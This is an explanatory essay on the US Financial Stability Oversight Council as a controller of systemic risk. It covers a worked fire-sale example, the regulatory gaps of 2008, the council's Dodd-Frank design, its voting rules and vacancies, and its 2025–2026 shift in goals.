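# The Financial Stability Oversight Council as a Controller of Systemic Risk

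## Systemic risk, control loops and the gap found after 2008

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is a body of United States financial regulators, chaired by the Secretary of the Treasury, that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Congress created it in July 2010 in Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote much of American financial regulation after the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The council can place a large nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, under the supervision of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, and can make recommendations to the agencies whose heads sit on it. It deals with risk that no single company creates or can remove, a problem that also exists in other fields, including AI development.

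Systemic risk is the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working, badly enough to harm the wider economy. Definitions vary, and most are loose. *Financial Regulatory Reform* (Labonte 2010), a briefing for members of Congress, defines it as risk that could cause instability in large parts of the system. It also cites the International Monetary Fund's complaint that people tend to recognise systemic risk only when they see it, which normally means after a string of banks has failed.

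### Ten funds and a falling price

In a simple example with made-up numbers, ten investment funds all own the same kind of asset. Each holds 100 of it, bought with 10 of its investors' money (its equity) and 90 of borrowed money. Each fund's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its equity, is therefore 10, and the fund keeps it there, perhaps because its lenders insist.

If prices now fall by 2%, a fund's assets are worth 98. It still owes 90, so its equity falls to 8, which supports only 80 of assets at a leverage of 10. The fund has to sell 18 of assets and repay debt with the proceeds. At this leverage, a fund must sell 9 for every 1 it loses.

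Suppose every 100 of sales lowers the price by 1%, whoever the seller is. If only one fund is in this position, its sales of 18 lower the price by a further 0.18%, which is negligible. If all ten are, they sell 180 in total and lower the price by a further 1.8%, nearly as much as the initial shock.

The fall in price causes further losses, which lead to a second round of sales. The lone fund, which now holds 80, loses 0.18% of that, or 0.144, and sells nine times its loss, about 1.3. The price falls by about 0.013%, and the episode is more or less over. In the ten-fund case, each fund loses 1.8% of its 80, or 1.44, and sells 12.96. Together they sell 129.6, and the price drops by another 1.3%.

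| | One fund sells alone | Ten funds sell together |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the first round | 18 | 180 |
| Price fall from those sales | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| Sales in the second round | 1.3 | 129.6 |
| Price fall from those sales | 0.013% | 1.3% |
| Total price fall once the selling peters out, including the first 2% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
| Equity left in each fund, out of 10 | 7.8 | 4.9 |

(To keep the sums short, each fund sells at the price that held just before its own round of sales.)

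The funds, the shock and the leverage rule are the same in both columns, but each fund loses about a fifth of its equity in one and about half in the other. The difference is due to how many funds are doing the same thing at once, which does not appear on anyone's balance sheet. With two more identical funds, the first round of selling comes to 216, enough to push the price down by 2.16%. This fall is larger than the shock that caused it, although nothing about the original ten funds has changed.

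Systems theorists call systemic risk an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how a system's parts interact and can't be found by examining any part alone. The safety engineer Leveson (2011) gives the example of a valve in a chemical plant in *Engineering a Safer World*. An engineer can measure the valve's reliability on a bench, but the plant's safety depends on how the valve relates to everything else, and calling the valve itself "safe" means nothing without that context. *Don't Call It a Failure*, by the law professor Castellano, applies the same idea to finance. It distinguishes complicated systems, where output is proportional to input and an analyst can work through the parts one by one, from complex systems, where small causes can have very large effects and the whole can't be reduced to its parts. Castellano argues that finance is complex and that its systemic risk always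 comes from inside the system.

An examiner who visited any one of the ten funds would find little to object to, since the fund was at its leverage limit before the shock and returned to it after each round. Regulators call this kind of inspection microprudential because it covers the dangers a firm faces and how the firm guards against them. Macroprudential regulation covers dangers to the system. Labonte describes how an inspector with only the microprudential brief could study how a firm's actions affect the firm and overlook how they affect everyone else. The ten-fund case is worse, because the rule that protects each fund's lenders also forces the funds to sell. Castellano argues more generally that law is one of the sources of financial instability, rather than a corrective that stands outside finance. The ten-fund case supports the narrower claim that a rule that is sensible for one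 fund can be harmful when all ten follow it.

In real markets, buyers step in, funds hold different assets, and the effect of sales on prices is much less regular. Fire sales are also only one way that distress spreads. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a money market fund that held the bank's short-term debt could no longer value its own assets at par. Its investors rushed to withdraw, and the run spread through the whole money market industry, as Labonte recounts.

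### What a controller needs

The standard engineering description of how a process is kept within safe limits is a control loop, which consists of a controller, its control actions, the process and feedback. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees is a controller. Its control action is switching a boiler on and off, and its feedback is a thermometer reading. The controller can also be an organisation, and Leveson writes in her preface that the approach applies to any complex mix of people and technology, "even finance".

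She lists four conditions that a controller has to meet. For the ten funds they come out like this:

- It has a goal, such as to keep forced selling from feeding on itself. "Keep fund number seven solvent" is a different goal.
- It can act on the process. It might hold leverage down in advance, suspend the leverage limit in a panic, or buy assets when everyone else is selling.
- It has a model of the process, meaning its own picture of how the process works and what state it is in. Here the model would include the 9-for-1 rule and the effect of sales on prices.
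- It can observe the process. It would have to know what all ten funds hold and how much each has borrowed.

If any one of these is missing, the other three don't help much. A controller that meets all four can do a lot. Suppose it had required the funds to hold 20 of equity against their 100 of assets, a leverage of 5. The same 2% shock would then force each fund to sell 8 instead of 18, and the first round of sales would lower the price by 0.8% instead of 1.8%.

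The condition people most easily forget is the model. Leveson gives two examples in which the controls worked but the model was wrong. The software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring with the car deck doors open because he believed they were shut. Delays matter too, because orders take time to reach the process, the process takes time to respond, and sensors report only at intervals. If the ten funds disclosed their holdings once a quarter and the selling took a week, the controller would be relying on outdated information.

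Spencer (2012), in *Engineering Financial Safety*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports the political scientist Laurent Dobuzinskis's objection to this way of thinking about government. A thermostat stands outside the gas or fluid it controls, whereas much of what happens in a society is a system adjusting itself from within, and talk of "control" can blur the difference. The objection has some force in finance, where firms watch their regulators and change their behaviour in response. But it concerns how well a controller can work, and doesn't answer the more basic question of whether anyone was trying to control system-wide risk before 2008.

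### The evidence that nobody had the job

*Financial Regulation* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that no US financial regulator had the task of assessing risks across the entire financial system. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, did the work between April and December 2008, during the financial crisis. It counted almost a dozen federal agencies with a role in financial oversight, plus numerous self-regulatory organisations and hundreds of state agencies. Congress and the states had added these piece by piece over 150 years, often in response to the most recent crisis.

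As an example, GAO said that mortgage brokers, lenders, borrowers, securities underwriters, investors and rating agencies had all probably contributed collectively to the crisis, but no single regulator had a wide enough view to see the combined danger. Once firms began to fail, no formal mechanism existed to monitor market trends and limit the fallout. Three of the four conditions were therefore missing, namely a goal, observation and a means of action. In engineering terms, a hazard has a missing controller when no organisation has both the responsibility and the means to control it. In the same month, as GAO (2009) later noted, it added the modernisation of financial regulation to its list of high-risk areas of government.

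GAO's evidence is a strong account of who was responsible for what, but a weaker explanation of the crisis. GAO drew on its own earlier work, other studies, and forums with regulators, industry groups and consumer advocates. It said it did not try to identify every weakness in how regulators had used their existing authority. Its evidence therefore shows that no regulator was responsible for overseeing systemic risk, but not that assigning this responsibility would have prevented any part of the crisis.

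The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel of ten private citizens that Congress set up in 2009, concluded that the Treasury, the Fed and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lacked a clear grasp of the system they were overseeing. They thought the industry had spread its risk widely when it had concentrated it. In June 2007 two hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds) belonging to the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed because of their holdings of mortgage securities. The prevailing view in the Fed's discussions was that these funds were "relatively unique", though many others had the same exposures. This was a failure of the model, because the Fed mistook the ten-fund case for the one-fund case. There was also a failure of observation, since a month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives contracts had created.

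Spencer analyzes the same events with engineering tools. She worked in finance as a technology consultant during the crisis. Leveson supervised her thesis, so her use of Leveson's framework isn't an independent check on it. She treats the fall of Bear Stearns in March 2008 as an industrial accident in which the bank's balance sheet was the machine that broke.

In her timeline, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the big investment banks, inspected Bear's pool of liquid assets on March 3 and found "no significant issues". On March 10 Bear reported a cushion of $18 billion, and the rating agency Moody's downgraded fifteen mortgage securities that Bear had issued. The next day Goldman Sachs declined a routine trade involving a Bear position of about $5 million, though it agreed a day later for a higher fee. The press reported the refusal, and on March 12 Bear had to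 pay $1.1 billion to meet margin calls, which are demands for more collateral. On March 13 Bear told the SEC that it would not be able to operate normally the next day.

Spencer attributes the speed to the market's two roles. A bank learns the state of its balance sheet from market prices and others' willingness to trade, and it can change the balance sheet only by dealing in that same market. The market is therefore both its sensor and its lever. By the time the sensor shows trouble, the bank can no longer use the market to fix it, because the people who would have to lend or buy have seen the same information. Unlike a dam, she points out, a sound bank can be endangered by a rumour if enough customers believe it.

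She lists "No regulatory oversight or understanding of systemic complexity" among the failures behind the collapse. In her account, regulators wrongly assumed that one institution could fail without affecting the entire financial system, and that trouble at lightly regulated firms would hurt only the investors directly exposed to them. She also sees a version of Leveson's valve in the regulators' main tool, capital requirements, which set the minimum a firm must hold to absorb losses. These requirements rest on the tacit idea that a system of safe banks is a safe system.

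Spencer's thesis treats all federal regulators, including the Fed, the SEC and the Treasury, as a single controller, which seriously limits what it can prove. She explains that she didn't know enough about how the agencies worked, so a more detailed model would have been guesswork. But the missing-controller diagnosis concerns gaps between agencies, and a model with only one controller can't show them. She even gives that controller the duty to monitor "inter-connectedness of financial system", a duty that GAO could not find any agency holding. It is also uncertain whether the regulators believed what she says they believed, because elsewhere she reads the rescue of Bear as a sign that officials knew how much damage one failure could do and had chosen not to plan for it.

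She also could not identify one "top" for her top-down analysis, and she saw this as a flaw in the system itself. This observation, perhaps her most useful here, led her to recommend a single oversight body for the whole financial sector.

### The case that regulators already had the power

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that officials were badly informed, but it also concluded that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". The SEC could have required more capital at the big investment banks and halted risky practices there. The New York Fed and others could have restrained Citigroup. The Fed was the only body with the authority to set prudent mortgage-lending standards across the country, and it didn't set them. Where regulators lacked a power, they could have asked for it, but too often they lacked the political will.

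If this is right, a new agency with a new mandate addresses the wrong problem. Labonte reports that opponents of a systemic regulator made this argument in 2009 and 2010, saying that officials already had the authority they needed, used it poorly and failed to spot the danger until it was too late. He adds a second objection that starts from nearly the opposite premise, that system-wide crises may by nature be the ones nobody foresees or can neutralise. A systemic regulator would then be ineffective at best. At worst it would discourage useful risk-taking, since an agency that is blamed for crashes and gets no credit for growth has a strong incentive to be too cautious. Another worry was moral hazard, the tendency of people to take bigger risks when they expect a rescue.

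The commission's report is not a neutral source, since only the six Democratic members endorsed it (Insurance Journal, 2011). Three of the other members rejected "as too simplistic the hypothesis that too little regulation caused the crisis", as quoted in RTTNews' *Commission Cites "Widespread" Regulatory Failure As Cause Of Financial Crisis*. Spencer objects that the commission's account of Bear Stearns relies on hindsight and on finding villains. She has a point, though her own analysis also benefited from hindsight.

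The claim about power holds up for some parts of the system but not for others. The SEC had power over capital at the investment banks that it did not use, and using it would have had the same kind of effect as the cut from 10 to 5 in the worked example. But the commission itself described gaps in oversight of privately traded derivatives and of the shadow banking system, the firms and markets that do what banks do without bank regulation. Labonte reviews the Fed's existing authority item by item and finds a good deal of it, but still concludes that neither the Fed nor any other regulator could identify and address gaps in regulation that seemed to pose systemic risk.

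Both camps largely agree that officials misunderstood the system. People in government argued about whether there was a housing bubble, but according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, senior officials did not recognize that a burst bubble could bring down the entire financial system. This also weakens the strong form of the claim that nobody could have seen the crisis coming, because officials had access to most of the relevant information but nobody was responsible for putting it together.

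The two camps disagree about whether the duty would have changed anyone's conduct. On the missing-controller view, an official with clear responsibility for the whole system will seek out the information and press for action. On the other view, officials held back because of ideology, lobbying and reluctance to stop a boom, and a new mandate removes none of these. A body made up of existing regulators should therefore do markedly better than its members did alone if the first view is right, but lack the will to act, as they did, if the second is. The evidence from before 2008 can't decide between the two views because no one had the duty then.

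### The Federal Reserve or a council

The Fed was the obvious candidate. In March 2008, the month Bear Stearns fell, the Treasury under Henry Paulson published a blueprint that would have made the Fed a "market stability regulator", with broad authority to gather and disclose information, work with other agencies on their rules, and take corrective action when the stability of the whole market called for it. This would have given one agency nearly all the parts of a control loop. GAO thought that a single entity of this kind might have prevented some past crises. But it also thought that if the Fed oversaw companies that were not banks, investors might assume the government stood behind those companies and take bigger risks with them.

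The Obama administration's 2009 plan still gave the Fed many of a systemic regulator's duties, but placed a council of regulators beside it to deal with gaps. Congress moved further toward a council. *Financial Stability Reform* (2010), a side-by-side comparison of the proposals as of January 2010, sets the council in the bill that the House passed on December 11, 2009 next to a "similar agency" in the draft that Senator Christopher Dodd had released a month earlier. Dodd's version would have been stronger, an independent agency with regulators on its board and the power to make dangerous companies sell some of their holdings. The bill that the Senate passed on May 20, 2010 included a council by then. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Financial Services Regulatory Consolidation* notes that none of the main plans proposed a single regulator for all of finance, like those in Japan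 and, at the time, Britain.

Why a council? The reasons are partly a matter of inference, and several seem to have pulled the same way.

One factor was distrust of the Fed. It had just presided over the worst crisis in more than 75 years, and it already had wide powers that its critics thought it had misused. The House Financial Services Committee's *The Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of 2009* (2009) places a section restricting the Federal Reserve until an audit had reported before the section on the council. Labonte notes that people used the Fed's independence from elected politicians as an argument on both sides. An agency that politicians can't easily pressure may be more willing to restrain a popular boom, but that independence is also a concern if the agency could intervene in any part of the financial system.

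Bailouts were also contentious. The stated purposes of the bill that came out of the Senate Banking Committee's *The Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010) included ending "too big to fail" and protecting taxpayers from further rescues. The Fed is the lender of last resort, meaning it lends in a panic when nobody else will. Giving it permanent oversight of insurers and investment firms as well would have encouraged the assumption of government backing that GAO had warned about.

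A council also suited a system in which knowledge was spread across agencies. The agencies had their own specialists and saw different firms, and their differences were sometimes useful. When American regulators negotiated the international capital rules known as Basel II, their disagreements irritated Congress and weakened the country's bargaining position. But one regulator told GAO that the extra safeguards those disagreements produced looked wise after the banks' losses in the crisis. A council could also leave most of the existing agencies in place with their jurisdictions intact, which tends to help a bill pass.

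Congress also had to decide how much authority to give the new body. According to Labonte, very broad authority would cover dangers that no one had anticipated, but it would shift power from Congress to the executive and tempt the body to expand its mission. Narrow authority would avoid those problems, but the body might need a new law to address a newly discovered risk. One 2009 Senate draft gave a council broad authority by naming it the systemic risk regulator of the United States. The two bills that passed instead divided the duties among several regulators and gave many of the important ones to the Fed, while removing some of the Fed's other powers and adding checks on others.

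President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* says the new council's task is "to identify (but not rectify)" emerging threats and gaps in regulation. The Act gave the Fed the power to regulate the systemically significant firms.

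## Who sits on the council and how it decides

Of the four things a controller needs, a goal was the easiest for Congress to supply, since it only had to write one into law. Section 112 of the Dodd-Frank Act, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, gives the council three purposes, which are to find risks to the country's financial stability, to strengthen market discipline and to deal with new threats as they appear. The risks may come from large, interconnected banks and nonbank financial companies, or from outside finance. Promoting market discipline means ending the expectation of government rescues, which was the source of the moral hazard that worried people in 2009.

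This is a rather thin goal for a controller. Section 112 doesn't define financial stability, so it sets no target like the thermostat's 20 degrees. The council must identify risks and respond to threats, but the section doesn't make it responsible for keeping the system stable. The closest thing to a target is a statement that each voting member must sign when the council sends Congress its annual report. The member must either say that public bodies and private firms are doing everything they reasonably can to keep the system stable, or say what more they should do.

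The section also lists fourteen duties. The main ones are to:

- collect information from regulators and, where necessary, direct the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a Treasury office that Congress created alongside the council, to collect it from companies;
- monitor financial markets for threats, and help agencies share information and coordinate their rules;
- identify gaps in regulation that could endanger the system;
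- place a nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision (designation), and recommend stricter standards for such companies and for large banks;
- identify the financial market utilities, companies that clear or settle payments or trades between other financial firms, that matter to the whole system;
- recommend that regulators tighten the rules for an activity that could spread trouble from firm to firm;
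- provide a forum where agencies can discuss new developments and settle disputes over jurisdiction;
- report to Congress and testify every year.

Most of the council's duties are to monitor, discuss and advise. It can use its own vote to subject only nonbank financial companies and financial market utilities to tougher oversight.

### Fifteen seats

The council has ten voting members and five who only advise. The table lists the voting seats and who attended for each on September 29, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

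| Voting seat | Main responsibility | Present on September 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of the Treasury (chair) | Economic policy and public finances | Scott Bessent |
| Federal Reserve | Monetary policy, bank holding companies | Kevin Warsh |
| Comptroller of the Currency | National banks | Jonathan Gould |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Deposit insurance, failed banks | Travis Hill |
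| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities markets, investment funds | Paul Atkins |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures and many other derivatives | Michael Selig |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Consumer loans and other products | Mark Paoletta (acting) |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) | The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | William Pulte |
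| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | Credit unions | John Crews |
| Independent member with insurance expertise | None outside the council | Nobody |

The non-voting members are the directors of the Office of Financial Research and the Federal Insurance Office, plus three state regulators, one each for insurance, banking and securities. Their fellow state regulators choose these three.

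The insurance member is the only voting member who doesn't run an agency. States regulate insurance in America, so there was no federal insurance regulator to fill the seat. The Federal Insurance Office is part of the Treasury, so if its director had held the seat, the Treasury would have had two of the ten votes.

Several of these agencies are run by a board or commission, but only its head sits on the council, and the head alone decides how to vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) notes that other commissioners have no right to attend council meetings, and that SEC commissioners reportedly complained about this in 2014.

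### How many votes, and who can block

Unless the Act provides otherwise, the council decides by a majority of the voting members "then serving", a phrase in section 111 of the Act, which the U.S. Code prints just before the purposes. That covers the annual budget and the council's own rules of procedure. The more consequential powers need more votes:

- Designating a nonbank financial company takes two-thirds of the voting members then serving, and the Treasury Secretary has to be among them. The same goes for lifting a designation, and for designating a financial market utility or releasing it.
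- Setting aside a CFPB rule takes two-thirds. So does a recommendation on which agency should regulate something, or a finding that a very large bank poses a grave threat, which allows the Fed to restrict its business.
- One rarely mentioned power, to deny firms that deal in swaps (a kind of derivative) access to federal assistance, takes two-thirds including the Treasury Secretary and the heads of both the Fed and the FDIC.

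With all ten seats filled, a two-thirds vote requires seven members, so any four can block a designation. The Treasury Secretary can block one alone but needs the votes of six other members to impose one.

| Voting members serving | Votes for an ordinary decision | Votes for a designation, including the chair's | Members who can block one the chair supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
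| 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Because the required number of votes is rounded up, the effect of a vacancy depends partly on how many members remain. Going from ten members to nine lowers the requirement from seven votes to six, so it can't make a designation harder. If the departed member would have voted for the designation, the chair needs as many of the others as before, and if the member would have voted against it, the chair needs one fewer. Going from nine to eight can make a designation harder, because six votes are still required and there is one fewer possible supporter.

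The veto can block lifting a designation as well as making one, so companies tend to stay in or out of Fed supervision, wherever they already are. But every company starts outside, so a deadlock over a risk that nobody yet controls leaves it uncontrolled.

Absence matters too. A member who misses a meeting still counts as serving, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. FSOC's *Rules of Organization of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018) ban proxy votes and list eighteen kinds of decision, designations among them, on which an agency head can't normally pass the vote to a subordinate. On July 15, 2026, the FHFA sent an official acting on delegated authority, as FSOC's *READOUT* (2026) records. He could have voted on the budget, and had done so the previous September. Had the council voted on a designation that day, nine members would have counted and only eight could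 have voted, so three noes would have been enough to defeat it. (Members can also vote in writing between meetings, which makes an absence easier to repair.)

### Two empty chairs

The July 2026 list has neither an insurance member nor an OFR director. In both cases the office itself appears to have been vacant.

Thomas Workman, a former president of a life insurers' trade group, won Senate confirmation to the insurance seat in March 2018 for a six-year term, according to regreport.info's *Workman confirmed to 6-year term with financial stability council* (2018). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *A Simple Fix to Maintain FSOC's Insurance Expertise* pointed out that the original Act made no provision for a member to stay on after the term ended. Congress amended the Act in 2017 to allow up to 18 more months, which for Workman ran to about September 2025. FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability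 Oversight Council* (2025) show Bessent thanking him for his service at the meeting on September 10 that year. The attendance list that FSOC (2025) published in December has no insurance member, nor do its lists for March 2026 and later. These records suggest that the seat has been vacant for about a year, though none is a formal notice of a vacancy.

By the arithmetic above, that vacancy doesn't make a designation harder. But the council has lost Workman, the only voting member who had no agency to run, and three of the four companies it has designated were insurers.

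The Congressional Research Service reports that the OFR has had no permanent director since 2022. Its acting director, James Martin, still attended as a member in September 2025. By May 2026 Lincoln Foran was "performing the duties of the Director", and FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026) list him among the guests. The OFR's seat has no vote, so this doesn't affect any majority, but the person running the council's research office no longer attends as a member.

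### Nine members with another job

Every other voter runs an agency with its own statute, industry and budget, and Congress will judge them mostly on how they run it. A credit union regulator who lets credit unions fail will have to explain it, but probably won't have to explain overlooking a danger building up between hedge funds and banks.

Suppose the SEC regulates the ten funds from the earlier example and could halve their leverage. In a normal year, doing so would mostly mean lower returns for the investors the SEC exists to protect and complaints from the fund managers it deals with every day. The benefit would be a smaller fire sale once in a long while, and much of it would go to banks and insurers that hold the same assets but answer to other regulators. An SEC chair who leaves the leverage alone may be following the agency's statute exactly. The Congressional Research Service's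 2018 report *Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)* attributes gaps and overlaps in regulation partly to such differences in "policy missions and authorities" and predicts that the gaps and overlaps will continue despite the council.

The minutes for September 2025 contain some examples. Kyle Hauptman, then chairman of the NCUA, told the council that the banking regulators' actions under the previous administration had hurt credit unions, because suppliers who found American banks difficult to work with had left the country. Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, said that his agency's low tolerance for risk after 2008 had pushed activities out of banks and into the rest of finance, where "the risk did not disappear". He proposed letting national banks take more risk. He may be right, but whether a given activity is safer inside or outside banks depends on the whole system, and his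 agency supervises only part of it. At the same meeting, the council's own staff, rather than any single agency, took up something like that wider question with a plan to study how post-crisis rules had discouraged banks from supporting markets and moved trading to nonbanks.

Open conflict is rare. The Act has a formal procedure for disputes over which agency should regulate what, but according to the Congressional Research Service, no agency has ever used it. The procedure produces only a nonbinding recommendation, so an agency would have little reason to make a dispute public, though the members may also have had nothing to dispute.

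### The case for a council of regulators

*Testimony of Amias Gerety* (2024) gives the best defence of the design. Gerety was the council's first employee and later ran its office at the Treasury, so he is obviously attached to it, but he concedes that the council's own powers are "quite limited in scope". He argues that its strength is its view of the whole system and its ability to force agencies to stop working in isolation.

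The members also bring powers that the council lacks. The Fed can set capital requirements for large banks, the SEC can write rules for funds, and the FDIC can wind up a failed bank. A new systemic regulator would have had to take these powers from the agencies or ask them for help, as the council does. The council also draws on the agencies' specialists. When it reviewed financial market utilities in May 2026, officials from the SEC, the CFTC and the Fed each presented on the utilities they supervise.

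Gerety also recalls that the signed statement to Congress did more than the staff's analysis to make members engage with every part of the annual report. This supports the view, disputed in the debate about 2008, that an official who has to answer for the system will pay attention to it. But it is one insider's recollection, and he says that memories of the crisis motivated everyone in those early days. The signature may matter less to members who took office fifteen years later.

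Another argument for a council is that it spreads power. No single official can place an insurer under the Fed's supervision, and ten members working under different statutes are less likely to overlook the same risks or be too eager for the same policies. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that coordination under the Treasury Secretary may instead strengthen the Treasury's control over regulators that Congress meant to be independent.

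Which of these happens depends on how independent the members are. If presidents can't easily remove agency heads, a new Treasury Secretary has to persuade colleagues from a previous administration. If a president can replace them all, the two-thirds rule is a much weaker check, because the ten votes can come to depend on one person's wishes. The Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump and a majority of the Supreme Court have taken steps that may curb agencies' independence. National Mortgage News' *Senate Dems press White House to fill vacancies on FDIC, NCUA* reported that in June 2026 the Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee complained about purely partisan boards at the FDIC, the SEC and the NCUA. Minority-party members of those boards never had a vote on the council, but they could object inside the agencies whose heads did.

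### Staff, money and the agenda

The Treasury Secretary, as chair, has more influence than a vote and a veto provide. Under the council's rules, the Secretary can call meetings, draws up the agenda, directs the staff and proposes the budget. But a majority of the other members can also call a meeting, and they have to approve the budget and the appointment of an executive director. The Congressional Research Service says that, in practice, the council's priorities are those of whoever is chair.

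The council has a small staff at the Treasury. In fiscal 2024 it had the equivalent of 36 full-time employees and a budget of $11 million. The OFR had 162 employees and a separate budget of $119 million that year. An assessment on bank holding companies with more than $250 billion in assets pays for both, so neither depends on Congress for annual funding.

For fiscal 2027 the council approved $9,337,069 for its office at the Treasury and the office of the insurance member. That is about 14% less than the $10.9 million it spent in fiscal 2025, and 37% less than the $14.8 million it had budgeted for that year. The fiscal 2026 budget was $10.1 million. The council separately reimburses the FDIC for planning how to wind up large failing firms, at a cost of $4.77 million in 2025.

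These sums understate the council's resources, because agencies can lend it employees free of charge and their specialists do much of the work for its committees. But borrowed staff return to their agencies, and the permanent staff report day to day to the Treasury Secretary. If the Secretary loses interest in a risk, no other council member has staff whose main job is to pursue it.

### Each chair's idea of stability

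The council's treatment of climate change shows how much its goal can change. Under Secretary Janet Yellen, it adopted charters for a committee on climate-related financial risk in December 2021 and an advisory committee on the same subject in October 2022. On September 10, 2025, with Bessent in the chair, it voted unanimously to abolish both because, he said, the council did not consider climate change a risk to financial stability. Two members at that meeting, Workman and the Fed's Jerome Powell, had been on the council when it set up the committees.

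The council changed its general aims at the same meeting. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official in charge of its staff, said they had been adapting its work to "the Chairperson's economic agenda" where that bore on financial stability. Since 2010, she said, people had generally understood stability as the system's ability to absorb shocks without losses spilling over into the wider economy. She thought this had led to too much effort on "trying to build the perfect levee" and to bloated rules that distorted markets. The council's understanding of stability would now include economic growth and economic security, which here means protecting things like energy supplies and digital networks. The council would also revisit its guidance on designating companies, and it proposed a new version in 2026.

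Bessent defended the change before the Senate Banking Committee in February 2026. "Economic stagnation is itself a threat to financial stability," he said, according to The Hawk, an Indian news outlet. He criticised earlier councils for describing nearly every major market as a vulnerability, and warned against a system with no risk, which he called "the stability of the graveyard". Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the administration of weakening guardrails and ignoring risks. She said Congress had created the council "to protect families" and that rolling back oversight could invite another crisis.

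The Act gives Bessent's position some support. Growth isn't among the council's three purposes, but one of its fourteen duties is to make recommendations that improve the "efficiency, competitiveness, and stability" of American markets. The first purpose also covers risks from outside finance, which could include an oil embargo, a cyberattack or climate change. In practice, which of these the council focuses on depends on the chair's priorities.

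The argument that economic growth supports financial stability is reasonable up to a point. Borrowers with rising incomes default less, and at the September 2025 meeting Bessent cited Japan's lost decades and the eurozone debt crisis as cases where stagnation came before financial trouble. Skinner added that rapid credit growth without real economic growth is a strong predictor of crises. But it is hard to tell in time whether real growth is supporting a credit boom, since the American economy was also growing during the housing boom that ended in 2007.

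The wider definition also creates a conflict that the old one didn't have. Halving the ten funds' leverage would make a crash milder, but would probably reduce lending and investment somewhat in the meantime. If stability were the council's only goal, it would at least know to favor the restriction, but because it counts growth as part of stability, it has to decide how much growth to give up for a milder crash, and the minutes contain no rule for that. Any lost lending and investment is visible every year, whereas the benefit is a crisis that doesn't happen, for which, as Gerety remarks, the council will never get any credit. The council will therefore tend to decide against restrictions in calm years, even when they are worth having.

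Private credit, or loans that investment funds rather than banks make directly to companies, is an early test. Warren said at the February hearing that it "looks like a ticking time bomb". Three months later, Bessent told the council that the Treasury would keep monitoring the sector but had not identified any stress spreading from it to the rest of the financial system.

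## How the council gathers information about risk

When Bessent reported no stress spreading from private credit, he was describing what the Treasury's staff could see. Private credit loans rarely trade, so they have no market price, and little information about the borrowers is public. An agency with no data on a market will report no trouble there whether or not there is any. The council's information and its understanding of the system therefore limit how good its decisions can be.

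### From a firm's books to the annual report

Most of the council's information comes from its member agencies, which gather it for their own purposes. Banks file quarterly accounts, the Call Reports, with the banking regulators. Advisers to hedge funds and other private funds report to the SEC on the confidential Form PF.

The council can require reports from a bank holding company or a nonbank financial company if the agencies don't have the information it needs. Gerety counts this among the few powers the council holds itself. The council must act through the OFR, coordinate with the company's regulator first, and rely on existing data whenever possible. Section 153 backs these requests with a subpoena, a legal order that a federal court can enforce. Before issuing one, the OFR's director must find in writing that the office needs the data and has coordinated with the regulator.

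On paper, these powers come close to meeting the observation condition, since they reach financial companies that no federal agency supervises. The duty to use existing data first spares companies from reporting the same data twice. But it also means the OFR usually starts from forms that a regulator designed to check one firm's safety or protect its investors.

Combining data from several agencies takes extra work. The OFR promotes the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that lets analysts recognise the same company in different data sets. Such a code would have helped the New York Fed trace Lehman's derivatives in 2008. The number of codes issued worldwide rose from just under 2 million in fiscal 2021 to about 3.1 million in fiscal 2025. The OFR also ran a shared platform, the Joint Analysis Data Environment, where staff from different member agencies could work on the same data. According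 to the OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026*, the platform was still gaining users and data sets in fiscal 2024. The OFR has since closed the platform and kept only its internal system.

Committees of agency staff then discuss the findings. In the Systemic Risk Committee, staff from all the agencies share information about recent events, and another committee monitors clearing and settlement. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes new groups on markets, households, AI and crisis preparedness. Senior deputies meet about every two weeks to oversee the committees and prepare the council's agenda.

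The agency heads met four times in 2025, the legal minimum. Treasury staff brief them on current topics and on a quarterly financial stability monitor, which covers banks, markets, household finances and innovation. In March 2026 the topics included private credit and the growing investment in AI, according to Sabah's *FSOC, banka dışı şirketleri faaliyet temelli değerlendirecek* (2026). In July they included supply chains and cybersecurity. The council's public summaries of these briefings list the topics but give no figures. Once a year the council votes on a long public report to Congress.

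Because each step takes time, the report that the council approved in December 2025 uses hedge fund figures from the end of June 2025. Its estimate for local government investment pools, which hold about $900 billion of public money, dates from the second quarter of 2024, roughly eighteen months before the report. Old figures are good enough for following a slow build-up of debt, but they are little use in a run like the one on Bear Stearns, which went from a clean inspection to the brink of failure in ten days.

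### SRISK, a measure of the whole system

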